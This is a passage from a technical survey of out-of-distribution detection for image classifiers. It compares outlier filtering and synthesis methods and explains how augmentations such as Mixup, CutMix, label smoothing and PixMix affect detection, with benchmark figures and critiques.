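| ET-OOD, an earlier method that sorts by clustering | 22.8% |
| PSA without the discarded group | 20.5% |
| PSA | 13.1% |

Plain OE, which doesn't filter out ID images, did no better than ordinary training. Forcing every image into one of the two groups also made PSA worse. Errors can build up in the final round of training, which lowered PSA's rate from 19.0% to 13.1% but raised ET-OOD's from 22.8% to 24.9% and another clustering method's from 36.2% to 44.4%. Peng and colleagues attribute the increases to the larger number of wrong assignments in the clustering methods, which the network then learns more thoroughly.

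PSA can also fail badly with the wrong thresholds. When it admitted images above the 60th percentile as ID and images below the 2nd as outliers, it accepted 87.4% of test outliers, far more than ordinary training. The thresholds behind the 13.1% gave the lowest rate of the 27 combinations the paper reports, so some of the advantage may come from tuning on the test outliers, although several neighboring settings came close. The result also calls for caution because one of the six test sets comes from Tiny ImageNet, like the unlabelled training data.

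### Sampling outliers in feature space

If no suitable outliers are available, an engineer can generate them from the ID data. VOS, which Du, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022, does this in the feature space and produces no images. It takes the features of the labelled training images and fits a Gaussian, or bell curve, to each class:

$$\phi(x) \mid y = k \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma)$$

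Here $\mu_k$ is the average feature vector of class $k$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. VOS draws many points from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely ones as virtual outliers. For a single feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a density cutoff of 0.01 keeps only points more than 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. The training loss then trains the network to separate these points from real ID features by their energy.

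This takes little compute because a virtual outlier enters the network just before the last layer. The earlier layers never process it, so they are not directly trained to extract features from unfamiliar pictures. In OE, every outlier passes through the whole network.

The Gaussian assumption is another weakness, because a class may form several clusters or a curved shape. Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds with many classes and say that VOS has had trouble even with CIFAR-100. For the CIFAR-100 claim they cite a 2022 comment by Umar Khalid, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

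NPOS, which Tao and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't assume that the ID features form any particular shape. It measures how far each ID feature is from its $k$-th nearest neighbor, treats the most isolated features as the edge of the data, and samples new points around them. It then keeps the new points that are farthest from the ID features by the same measure. For example, if the features are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, and $k = 2$, then 1 is the most isolated because its second-nearest neighbor is 0.8 away, so NPOS samples around it. Of two candidates at 0.8 and 1.3, NPOS keeps 1.3, because its second-nearest ID feature is 1.0 away, compared with 0.5 for the candidate at 0.8.

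Both methods have to find points that lie outside the ID data and cover many kinds of outlier. *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) still calls sampling diverse and representative outliers a key challenge. A virtual outlier is also hard to inspect, because an engineer can't tell what kind of picture a list of feature values represents.

### Generating outlier images by diffusion

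Dream-OOD, from Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), turns such points into images. It uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps, usually guided by a text description. According to a chapter on the method in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), Dream-OOD uses the ID images and their class names to learn features that match the space in which the diffusion model represents text. It then samples points in regions where ID features are unlikely, and the diffusion model decodes each point into an image. A point some distance from the features for "truck" might yield a strange vehicle that belongs to none of the ID classes.

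An engineer can look at these pictures, pass them through the whole network and train with an ordinary outlier loss. The chapter reports that training with them can improve detection. It describes the method as needing only ID images and class names, but the diffusion model was trained on a large collection of other pictures, so, like CLIP, it brings in outside data indirectly.

Two methods from 2025 generate the outliers differently. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ID features nearest to the boundary between classes, pushes them across it and decodes the results with a diffusion model. It reports a 29.64% decrease in average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 compared with the best earlier method. The method depends on stopping in the ambiguous region near the boundary, because an image of a cat pushed too far toward the dog class may become an ordinary image of a dog, which is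 still ID. *GOOD* (2025) skips matching image features to text. It uses gradients at each stage of image generation to steer the picture toward OOD regions, which its developers say makes the process more efficient and the outliers more varied.

Testing whether synthetic outliers can replace real ones requires comparing them with real outliers, not just with other synthetic ones. The 2018 GAN experiment made that comparison, but diffusion models produce far more convincing images, so its result may no longer hold. For text, *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on synthetic outliers sometimes generalized better than those trained on real ones. Where they did worse, more varied training data narrowed the gap. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, for instance, the difference in FPR95 from a reference model shrank steadily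 as the researchers added more synthetic datasets.

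## Mixup, CutMix and other augmentations: effects on detection

Data augmentation alters training images so that a network rarely trains on exactly the same image twice. Engineers use it mainly to improve accuracy, and it doesn't require outlier examples for training. But it also changes the network's confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it can make outliers easier or harder to detect.

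### What the methods do to one pair of images

Suppose the training data include a picture of a cat and a picture of a truck, each 32 by 32 pixels. The table shows how common augmentation methods might change the cat picture.

| Method | New image | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | The cat with a 16 × 16 square erased | 100% cat |
| RandAugment | The cat, rotated and darkened | 100% cat |
| AugMix | The cat averaged with altered copies of itself | 100% cat |
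| Mixup | Every pixel 75% cat and 25% truck | 75% cat, 25% truck |
| CutMix | The cat with a 16 × 16 patch of the truck pasted in | 75% cat, 25% truck |

RandAugment picks a few operations at random from a fixed list and applies them all at the same strength. The older AutoAugment searches for the combinations of operations that give the best accuracy on held-out images. AugMix passes an image through several short random sequences of operations, averages the results, and blends that average with the original. It also adds a loss that penalizes the network for predicting differently on the original and altered versions.

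CutMix divides the label by area. The patch covers 256 of the 1,024 pixels, so the truck gets 25%. Mixup draws a random share $\lambda$ and applies it to both pixels and labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Mixup blends two training images, with the mixing weight $\lambda$ drawn from a $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha = 0.2$, about 58% of blends are at least 95% one image. At $\alpha = 20$, about 95% of blends have a $\lambda$ between 0.35 and 0.65. MixOE uses the same blending formula, but the second image is an outlier.

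Mixup and CutMix therefore blend labels, while the other methods in the table keep the original label. Label smoothing softens the label without changing the image, which helps separate the effect of softer labels from the effect of altered images. It spreads a share $\beta$ of the target evenly over all classes. With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the target for the cat image becomes 91% cat and 1% for each other class.

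### Reasons to expect better or worse detection

Augmentation can make a network rely less on accidental cues. If most trucks in the training images stand on asphalt, the network may confidently classify any picture of asphalt as a truck. Cutout sometimes erases the asphalt, so the network also has to learn what a truck looks like.

Blended labels can also reduce overconfidence because, like LogitNorm, they prevent the network from continually lowering its loss by making its logits larger. With a target of 75% cat and 25% truck, the loss is lowest when the cat logit exceeds the truck logit by $\log 3$, or about 1.10, and a larger difference raises the loss.

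Augmentations that keep the original label train the network to be confident about more unusual images. A network trained to classify an image of half a cat as a cat may become just as confident about an unknown animal that shares a few of a cat's features.

Blended labels carry a different risk, because they lower confidence on ID inputs too. For label smoothing, the loss on a training image $x$ with label $y$ splits into two terms:

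$$-(1-\beta)\log p(y \mid x) + \beta\, H(\mathcal{U}; p(\cdot \mid x))$$

The second term is the Outlier Exposure loss applied to a familiar image. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes this connection and reports that label smoothing worsened detection at every strength tested, even though it improved accuracy and calibration.

Lower confidence harms detection only if it changes how the inputs rank. Suppose an ID image has a largest logit of 20 and an outlier has one of 15. If training lowers the first by 40% and the second by 15%, the logits become 12 and 12.75, so the outlier looks more familiar than the ID image.

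### Conflicting results from 2019 to 2022

In *On Mixup Training*, Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) found that Mixup improved detection. They trained a network on STL-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, and tested it on unseen ImageNet classes and on random noise. With Mixup, AUROC rose from 80.6% to 83.3% on the ImageNet classes and from 73.3% to 95.9% on noise. Most of the benefit was on noise, the easier kind of outlier, and the detection test used only one network design.

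Their calibration tests covered more datasets and networks. One version blended the images but gave each blend the full label of the image with the larger share. This version did not bring the calibration benefit of full Mixup, so much of that benefit came from the softened labels. Too much blending made the network underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 2.3% to 1.9% at $\alpha = 0.4$ but rose to 10% at $\alpha = 1$.

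Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, found that detection got much worse instead. They trained a large network on CIFAR-100 with each method they compared, then averaged its detection error over seven outlier sets, two of which were noise. They chose the best threshold for each network. One of the methods, ShakeDrop, adds random disturbances inside the network during training. All the figures are error rates, so lower is better.

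| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.5% | 45.1% | 18.1% |
| Label smoothing | 16.7% | 46.5% | 17.6% |
| Cutout | 16.5% | 51.7% | 28.7% |
| Mixup | 15.6% | 42.8% | 39.1% |
| CutMix | 14.2% | 49.8% | 11.0% |
| ShakeDrop | 15.1% | 44.4% | 19.8% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 42.0% | 25.2% |

Mixup, ShakeDrop and added noise all made the network more robust to corruption but worse at detection, while CutMix made it less robust but better at detection. Label blending does not explain which methods detect poorly, since Cutout did badly without it and CutMix did best with it. Adding label smoothing to Mixup lowered the detection error from 39.1% to 28.6%, but adding it to ShakeDrop raised the error from 19.8% to 25.6%. Chun and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs, so some of these differences could be chance.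 *CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) also reports that Mixup and Cutout worsen overconfidence, but this is not independent confirmation because the same six researchers wrote both papers.

*RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) disputes the 2019 finding on Mixup, arguing that Mixup makes a network uncertain about nearly everything. The random mixing share is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network almost never trains on an untouched image with a full label. It learns to give softened predictions for ID inputs as well as outliers, which makes the two harder to separate.

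Their remedy, RegMixup, adds the Mixup loss to the ordinary loss instead of replacing it:

$$L_{\mathrm{RegMixup}} = \mathrm{CE}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x_i),\, y_i\bigr) + \eta\, \mathrm{CE}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x}),\, \tilde{y}\bigr)$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the target, and $\eta = 1$ worked well. The clean images keep the network confident on familiar inputs, which allows much stronger blends. When Pinto and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ for held-out accuracy on CIFAR-10, they got 0.3 for Mixup but 20 for RegMixup. A picture that is half cat and half truck resembles neither class well, so it acts as an artificial outlier, with a target split between two classes instead of all ten.

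The table shows results for a Wide Residual Network trained on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give AUROC for each set of test outliers.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 76.6% | 88.6% | 96.0% | 86.4% |
| Mixup | 97.0% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| RegMixup | 97.5% | 83.1% | 89.6% | 96.7% | 90.2% |
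| CutMix | 96.7% | 71.4% | 88.7% | 92.3% | 91.7% |
| AugMix | 96.4% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

A badly chosen score probably doesn't explain Mixup's poor results, since Pinto and colleagues picked a suitable score for each method. CutMix and AugMix helped on Tiny ImageNet but hurt on house numbers, so whether an augmentation appears to help can depend on which outliers a paper tests. RegMixup did better than ordinary training on all three outlier sets. Its advantage was small on ImageNet, where its AUROC on a deliberately difficult outlier set was 57.1%, compared with 56.0% for ordinary training. Training with RegMixup takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training.

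### The torchvision case

Torchvision is a widely used library that supplies trained image classifiers. Its second generation of models, v2, is more accurate than v1 but often much worse at detection. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) traced the decline to the training recipe. Both versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture and were trained on the same ImageNet data. From v1 to v2, accuracy rose from 76.2% to 80.9%, but AUROC fell from 83.0% to 72.8%. These AUROC figures use the largest logit as the familiarity score and are averaged over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups of OpenOOD v1.5. Average AUROC also fell from v1 to v2 for four other convolutional designs.

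The v2 recipe makes several changes at once. Two of them, random erasing and TrivialAugment, alter images but keep the label. Random erasing works much like Cutout and affects one image in ten, while TrivialAugment applies one random operation at a random strength. The recipe also adds label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix, trains for longer, changes the weight decay, and keeps a running average of the network's weights.

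To separate their effects, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-200 from scratch, adding one ingredient at a time and repeating each setup three times. The table compares two familiarity scores. The nearest-neighbor score measures how close an input's features are to those of training images, without using the logits. Both AUROC columns show averages of the near-OOD and far-OOD results in the supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*.

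| Recipe | AUROC, largest logit | AUROC, nearest neighbor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 87.0% | 86.5% | 86.4% |
| v1 + random erasing | 86.8% | 85.8% | 86.5% |
| v1 + TrivialAugment | 86.8% | 85.7% | 87.0% |
| v1 + Mixup ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 86.5% | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| v1 + CutMix ($\alpha = 1$) | 82.5% | 85.2% | 86.3% |
| v1 + label smoothing | 84.0% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| v1 + label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix | 83.3% | 85.7% | 86.9% |
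| v2 | 82.0% | 86.6% | 88.1% |

Label smoothing lowered AUROC by 3 points with the largest-logit score, although it doesn't alter the images. Random erasing and TrivialAugment, which do alter them, barely lowered it. Longer training and the new weight decay did not lower it, and weight averaging raised it slightly, to 87.8%.

Xiong and colleagues blame label smoothing and "mixup", their term for Mixup and CutMix combined. The separate results suggest that CutMix is mainly responsible, but its blends are also stronger in this recipe. When both methods used $\alpha = 1$, AUROC was 84.7% with Mixup and 82.5% with CutMix. At $\alpha = 10$, it was about 82% with either. Stronger blending thus did more harm, although it changes the images as well as the labels. When label smoothing was used alone, making it stronger didn't always do more harm. AUROC was 84.0% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 84.7% at $\beta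 = 0.5$.

The CIFAR experiments also suggest that softening the labels hurts detection. On CIFAR-10, TrivialAugment raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 93.7%. Label smoothing and the combination of Mixup and CutMix lowered it, one to 84.1% and the other to 86.6%, but the supplement's tables disagree about which figure belongs to which method. On CIFAR-100, TrivialAugment raised AUROC from 80.4% to 82.4%, and Mixup with CutMix lowered it to 75.1%.

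### Why the largest logit shrinks more on familiar inputs

With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, label smoothing changes the gradient on the correct logit from $p - 1$ to $p - 0.91$, so each training step raises that logit by less. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) compares correct and incorrect predictions. Label smoothing adds 0.09 to the gradient on the largest logit when the prediction is correct, which pushes the logit down, and subtracts 0.01 when it is wrong, which pushes the logit slightly up.

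Their paper is about telling correct predictions from wrong ones, but a similar effect could occur with outliers. The features that produce correct predictions would lose the most influence on the largest logit, and outliers have fewer of those features. Xiong and colleagues found on ImageNet-200 that label smoothing and the combination of Mixup and CutMix lowered the largest logit by a greater percentage on ID inputs than on outliers, while random erasing and TrivialAugment hardly changed it. They also prove that a larger percentage drop on ID inputs lowers the chance that an ID input outranks an outlier, as in the earlier example with logits of 20 and 15.

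### AugDelete: repairing a finished network

Since the nearest-neighbor score degraded much less, most of the damage seems to be in the last layer, which turns features into logits. AugDelete therefore retrains only that layer. It passes the training images through the network once, stores their features, and trains a new last layer on those features with ordinary labels and no added augmentation. In the experiments, the retraining took 15 epochs, and 10% of the training images were enough for a large improvement.

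The table gives average AUROC for v2 networks trained on ImageNet, using the largest logit as the score. Only Swin-T and ViT-B-16 are transformers.

| Network | AUROC before | AUROC after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.8% | 83.1% | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| RegNet | 75.3% | 82.3% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| Swin-T | 80.2% | 86.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| ViT-B-16 | 75.9% | 85.9% | 81.1% | 81.0% |

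The repaired ResNet-50 matches v1's AUROC of 83.0% and keeps most of v2's accuracy. Its FPR95 is still worse, at 63.1% compared with 53.0% for v1. If Xiong and colleagues followed OpenOOD in treating outliers as the positive class, these figures are the shares of ID images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

AugDelete can't repair the features. On the v2 ResNet-50, it raised the AUROC of NNGuide, a score that combines logits with nearest neighbors, from 65.8% to 77.5%, still well below v1's 86.7%. In the ImageNet-200 experiments, it recovered only about 0.9 of the 3 points lost to label smoothing. But on CIFAR-10, networks repaired with AugDelete had an AUROC of about 91%, higher than the original v1 network's.

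### AugRevise: changing the recipe

AugRevise trains a network from scratch. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and replaces ordinary Mixup with RegMixup plus another loss. It then applies AugDelete to the last layer.

The extra loss separates clean images from blends by their energy. Let $m = \max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)$ be the larger image's share of the blend. The loss compares two numbers:

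$$P_v = \frac{\sum_i e^{f_i(\tilde{x})}}{\sum_i e^{f_i(x)} + \sum_i e^{f_i(\tilde{x})}}, \qquad P_\lambda = \frac{m}{m+1}$$

The loss is the binary cross-entropy with $P_\lambda$ as the target for $P_v$, and is lowest when the two are equal. The clean image's negative energy is then higher than the blend's by $\log(1/m)$, which is 0.22 for an 80:20 blend and $\log 2$, or 0.69, for an equal blend. Xiong and colleagues describe $1/m$ as the ratio between the two largest logits, but in the formula it is the ratio between the two images' sums of exponentiated logits, so the loss requires only a small difference in energy.

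On ImageNet-200, the v1 recipe with RegMixup had an average AUROC of 87.0%, the same as v1 alone. Adding the new loss and the final AugDelete step raised it to 87.7%. The full AugRevise recipe reached 87.9%, and putting label smoothing back lowered this to 87.2%. The table compares full AugRevise with v1 training, using the largest-logit score.

| ID dataset | AUROC, v1 | AUROC, AugRevise | Accuracy, v1 | Accuracy, AugRevise |
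|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 80.4% | 83.7% | 77.3% | 82.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.0% | 87.9% | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| ImageNet-1K | 83.0% | 84.8% | 76.2% | 77.7% |

The gains on the two ImageNet datasets are modest, and the ImageNet-1K network is less accurate than torchvision's v2, which was trained for 600 epochs instead of 100. Fine-tuning an existing v2 network with AugRevise for 10 epochs gave an AUROC of 84.6% and an accuracy of 79.9%, close to the best of both versions.

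### How far label blending explains the conflict

Label blending explains the torchvision results well for scores that depend on the size of the logits, but detection varies greatly with the choice of score. On the v2 ResNet-50, the energy score had an AUROC of only 52.9%, close to guessing, while GEN, which is computed from the softmax probabilities, reached 82.5%. On v1 the two were almost equal, at 82.7% and 83.3%. The v2 network's outputs therefore still contained much of the information needed to recognize outliers, but the energy score no longer captured it.

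In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) found a similar dependence in a larger comparison of 56 ResNet-50 networks and 21 detectors on ImageNet. Average detection improved with accuracy up to the level of ordinary training, then declined slightly. The decline was pronounced for some detectors that reshape a network's internal activations, negligible for GEN, and absent for one other detector. Above ordinary accuracy, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was only −0.08, so higher accuracy alone is a poor predictor of worse detection. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to recipes such as Mixup, CutMix and torchvision v2, which narrow the range of the largest logits and make ID inputs and outliers overlap more.

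But blended labels don't always weaken detection, since RegMixup uses them and often improves it. RegMixup also trains on clean images with full labels, which seem to help but don't guarantee good detection. In the ImageNet-200 tests by Xiong and colleagues, its AUROC was 87.0% with strong blends ($\alpha = 10$) but only 81.5% with weak ones ($\alpha = 0.2$). A weak blend looks almost like a clean image, so it may be hard to train the network to be confident on clean images and less confident on blends.

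Augmentations that keep the original label can also harm detection. Cutout raised the detection error in tests by Chun and colleagues, and AugMix made house numbers harder to detect in tests by Pinto and colleagues. Label blending is the best-supported cause of poor detection in the torchvision models, but it doesn't explain all the conflicting results. A more direct test of its effect would be to train on blended images, give each one the full label of the image that contributes more, and measure detection. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained networks this way in 2019 but studied only their calibration.

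## How PixMix mixes fractals into training images

PixMix is a data augmentation method that blends training images with abstract pictures, mostly fractals, and keeps the original labels. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) designed it to improve several properties of a classifier at once, including calibration, outlier detection and robustness to corrupted images. Earlier augmentations had often improved one of these while worsening another. Chun and colleagues, for example, found that Mixup made their networks more robust to corruption but much worse at detecting outliers.

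### Fractals and feature visualizations

A fractal is a shape whose small parts resemble larger parts at many scales. A common way to generate one is with an iterated function system, a short list of rules for moving points, each of which brings any two points closer together. The computer starts from any point, applies a randomly chosen rule, draws a dot at the new position and repeats from there.

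Suppose each of three rules moves a point halfway toward a different corner of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). From (0.4, 0.4), the rule for the corner (1, 0) gives (0.7, 0.2). The rule for (0, 0) then gives (0.35, 0.1), and the rule for (0, 1) gives (0.175, 0.55). After thousands of steps, the dots form a triangle that consists of three half-size copies of itself, each of which consists of three smaller copies, and so on. Rules that also rotate or stretch produce ferns, spirals and branching shapes.

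Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues downloaded 14,230 fractals from curated collections on DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work. They did not generate their own because they thought generating varied ones would be a substantial research project in itself.

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2022) added 4,700 feature visualizations from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection. A feature visualization is a picture that strongly activates one part of a trained network. A program typically makes one by starting with noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to increase that activation. The visualizations in the mixing set come from the early layers of several image classifiers. These layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as stripes, grids and curves. The whole mixing set is available for download in the *PixMix* repository.

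### Randomness and structure

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues chose the pictures based on a hypothesis about complexity. They argue that earlier augmentations alter images, for instance by shifting them, or make them more random by adding noise, but add little structure. They distinguish two kinds of complexity.

Descriptive complexity is the length of the shortest full description of a picture, and pure noise maximizes it. A 32 × 32 color image has 3,072 pixel values. If each is a random whole number from 0 to 255, no method can describe such images in fewer than 24,576 bits on average. Structural complexity is how organized the picture is, and noise has little of it because its parts are unrelated. The triangle above has low descriptive complexity because three short rules describe it completely, but high structural complexity because it has organized detail at every scale.

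Fractal dimension is a popular measure of structural complexity. A line segment consists of two half-size copies of itself and has dimension $\log 2 / \log 2 = 1$. A filled square consists of four and has dimension $\log 4 / \log 2 = 2$. The Sierpinski triangle consists of three, so its dimension is $\log 3 / \log 2$, or about 1.58.

A calculation in a paper on a later fractal method suggests how structure could affect training. Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *$S^2$-FracMix*, consider a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, with an average of zero and covariance $\Sigma$. If $L$ is the loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the pixels, then

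$$\mathbb{E}[L(x + \delta)] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)$$

Training on the changed images therefore also makes the loss less sensitive to the kinds of change the added pictures cause. In noise, pixels vary independently, so training gives every pattern of change equal weight. In a structured picture, neighboring pixels tend to vary together. If two neighbors each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the variance is 1.9 in the direction where both change together and 0.1 in the direction where they change oppositely. Training then puts 19 times as much weight on the shared change. Fog and shadows also change neighboring pixels together, which could be why structured pictures prepare a network for them better than noise does.

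The approximation holds only for small changes, but PixMix's changes can be large. It also concerns the loss on known classes, so it doesn't predict whether outliers will become easier to detect.

### The algorithm

PixMix creates a new version of a training image each time the network trains on it:

1. With a probability of 50%, it applies one random standard operation to the image, such as rotating it or reducing the number of color levels.
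2. It draws the number of mixing rounds at random from 0 to $k$.
3. In each round, it picks either the mixing picture or a freshly altered copy of the original image, with equal probability. It blends this into the current image by addition or multiplication, again with equal probability.
4. The network trains on the result with the original label.

PixMix draws one mixing picture for each training image and reuses it in every round that needs one. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues set $k = 4$, which gives two rounds on average. At this setting, one image in ten is left unchanged, and about 61% of images are mixed with the mixing picture at least once.

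Let $p$ be a pixel's value in the current image and $q$ its value in the picture to be blended in, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In simplified form, addition with weights $a$ and $b$ gives $ap + bq$, and multiplication gives $p^a q^b$, a weighted geometric mean. If the image value is 0.6, the fractal value is 0.9, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, addition gives $0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66$ and multiplication gives $0.6^{0.8} \times 0.9^{0.2}$, or about 0.651. The results differ more where the fractal is dark. With a fractal value of 0.1, addition gives 0.50 and multiplication gives 0.42.

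Mixup uses convex weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues describe PixMix's weights as conic, meaning that they are also never negative but can have any sum. A PixMix blend can therefore be brighter or darker than both of its sources, or have higher or lower contrast than both.

*Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix*, from the OOD detection library pytorch-ood, shows the exact sampling. According to its header, much of the code is copied or adapted from the PixMix repository. Half the time, the code draws $a$ from $\mathrm{Beta}(\beta, 1)$ and $b$ independently from $\mathrm{Beta}(1, \beta)$. Their averages are 0.75 and 0.25 at $\beta = 3$, used for the CIFAR datasets, and 0.8 and 0.2 at $\beta = 4$, used for ImageNet.

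The other half of the time, the code sets $a$ to 1 plus a draw from $\mathrm{Beta}(1, \beta)$, and $b$ to the negative of a second draw from the same distribution. At $\beta = 3$, $a$ averages 1.25 and $b$ averages −0.25. A negative $b$ subtracts the mixing picture, so its bright areas darken the image. With weights of 1.2 and −0.2, the pixel in the example falls from 0.6 to 0.54 when mixed by addition and to 0.553 when mixed by multiplication. The paper's term "conic" doesn't cover these negative weights.

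The code also adjusts for weights that don't add up to 1. Its two operations are

$$ap + bq + \frac{1 - a - b}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(2p)^a(2q)^b$$

When the weights add up to 1, the adjusted formulas give the same results as the simple ones. With weights of 0.9 and 0.4, simple addition would give the example pixel a value of 0.90, while the adjusted formula gives 0.75. The adjustment treats middle gray as neutral, so blending two middle-gray pixels gives middle gray whatever the weights. Finally, the code clips values to the range 0 to 1.

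The choice of $k$ and $\beta$ has little effect on robustness. On CIFAR-100, nine combinations of $k$ from 2 to 4 and $\beta$ from 3 to 5 all gave a mean corruption error between 30.5% and 31.6%. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues did not report the same comparison for detection.

### The label on a blended image

PixMix and OE can use the same extra pictures, but they train the network toward different targets. OE would show the network a fractal alone, as an outlier with a uniform target. PixMix always blends the fractal with a training image, such as a truck, and the target stays 100% truck.

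Suppose a ten-class network gives an image a 60% probability of being a truck. If the image is a truck that PixMix has blended with a fractal, the gradient on the truck logit is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$, so training raises the logit. If the image is an outlier in OE, the gradient is $0.6 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so training lowers the logit. MixOE's gradient falls between these values because its target mixes the original label with the uniform distribution.

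PixMix raised the detection AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 77.7% to 89.3%, which Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues point out is puzzling. Training on altered images with their original labels might have made the network more likely to accept outliers, as Cutout seems to have done in the tests by Chun and colleagues.

A possible explanation is that the mixing picture carries no information about the label. PixMix picks it at random, so the same fractal can appear with apples, trucks and whales during training. Given only the fractal, the best prediction would be equal probability for every class, which is also the target in Outlier Exposure. The network may therefore learn to ignore such patterns and become confident only when it finds features of a known class. It would then assign low confidence to an outlier with unfamiliar textures but few of those features.

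This can't be the whole explanation, because random noise carries no information about the label either, yet adding it to training images made detection worse in tests by Chun and colleagues. They used a different network and different outliers, but the result suggests that the kind of picture matters too.

### Which pictures improve detection

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues tested this by changing only PixMix's mixing set. They trained a Wide Residual Network on CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs with each mixing set and averaged the detection AUROC over seven outlier sets. Three of the seven contained artificial images, two of noise and one of computer-generated blobs.

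| Mixing set | Mean corruption error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| Dead Leaves (overlapping colored squares) | 36.2% | 81.8% |
| FractalDB (black-and-white fractals) | 33.9% | 82.5% |
| StyleGAN (pictures from an untrained image generator) | 37.3% | 83.7% |
| Spectrum (random pictures with some statistics of photographs) | 36.1% | 85.8% |
| 300,000 real images from the web | 34.5% | 86.2% |
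| Feature visualizations only | 30.3% | 88.1% |
| Curated fractals only | 32.3% | 88.9% |
| Curated fractals and feature visualizations | 30.5% | 89.3% |

Researchers also use the 300,000 real images as outliers for OE. In PixMix, these images improved detection by 8.5 points over ordinary training, even though no training target marked them as unfamiliar.

Another experiment changed what the rounds could blend in. "Copies" here means altered copies of the training image itself.

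| Blended into the image | Mean corruption error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Copies only | 34.1% | 86.5% |
| Mixing pictures only | 31.1% | 89.7% |
| Both (standard PixMix) | 30.5% | 89.3% |
| Feature visualizations of the network during training | 31.4% | 86.7% |

Blending in copies alone raises AUROC by 8.8 points, about three quarters of PixMix's 11.6-point gain, so most of the improvement doesn't require fractals or any other outside pictures. Mixing pictures alone do slightly better than standard PixMix at detection, but the tables don't show how much results vary between training runs, so the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance. In the last row, the researchers kept computing new visualizations for the network as it learned. This was much slower than using ready-made ones and gave worse detection.

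Together, the tables only partly support the complexity hypothesis. All five alternative mixing sets gave a lower AUROC than blending in only copies. Only the curated fractals and the feature visualizations did better than copies alone, so they do seem to have a useful property that the other sets lack. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues conclude that this property is structural complexity.

FractalDB also consists of fractals, but training with it gave an AUROC 6.4 points lower than training with the curated fractals from DeviantArt. The DeviantArt fractals are in color, and people designed and selected them to be visually interesting. Color, variety or human selection could explain the difference as well as complexity could. The comparison also includes no measure of complexity, such as each set's average fractal dimension, so it can't show that detection improves with complexity. Training with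 black-and-white versions of the DeviantArt fractals would be a simple way to test the effect of color.

The feature visualizations come from trained networks, so they might pass on what those networks learned. To check this, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, mixing in only visualizations from a network with the same design and training data. Its AUROC was 85.1%, compared with 85.7% for the full mixing set and 79.7% for ordinary training, so knowledge from other designs or datasets can't explain the gain. Mixing in only fractals, which don't come from a trained network, gave 85.3%.

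PixMix also works with CutMix, which by itself lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 74.4%. The combination reached 89.5%, about the same as PixMix alone, and classification error fell from 20.3% to 19.9%.

### IPMix: fractals in patches and random pixels

PixMix blends the mixing picture into the whole image. *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) also blends it into patches, including long, thin, scar-like ones. With a 16 × 16 patch in a 32 × 32 image, the fractal affects only a quarter of the pixels.

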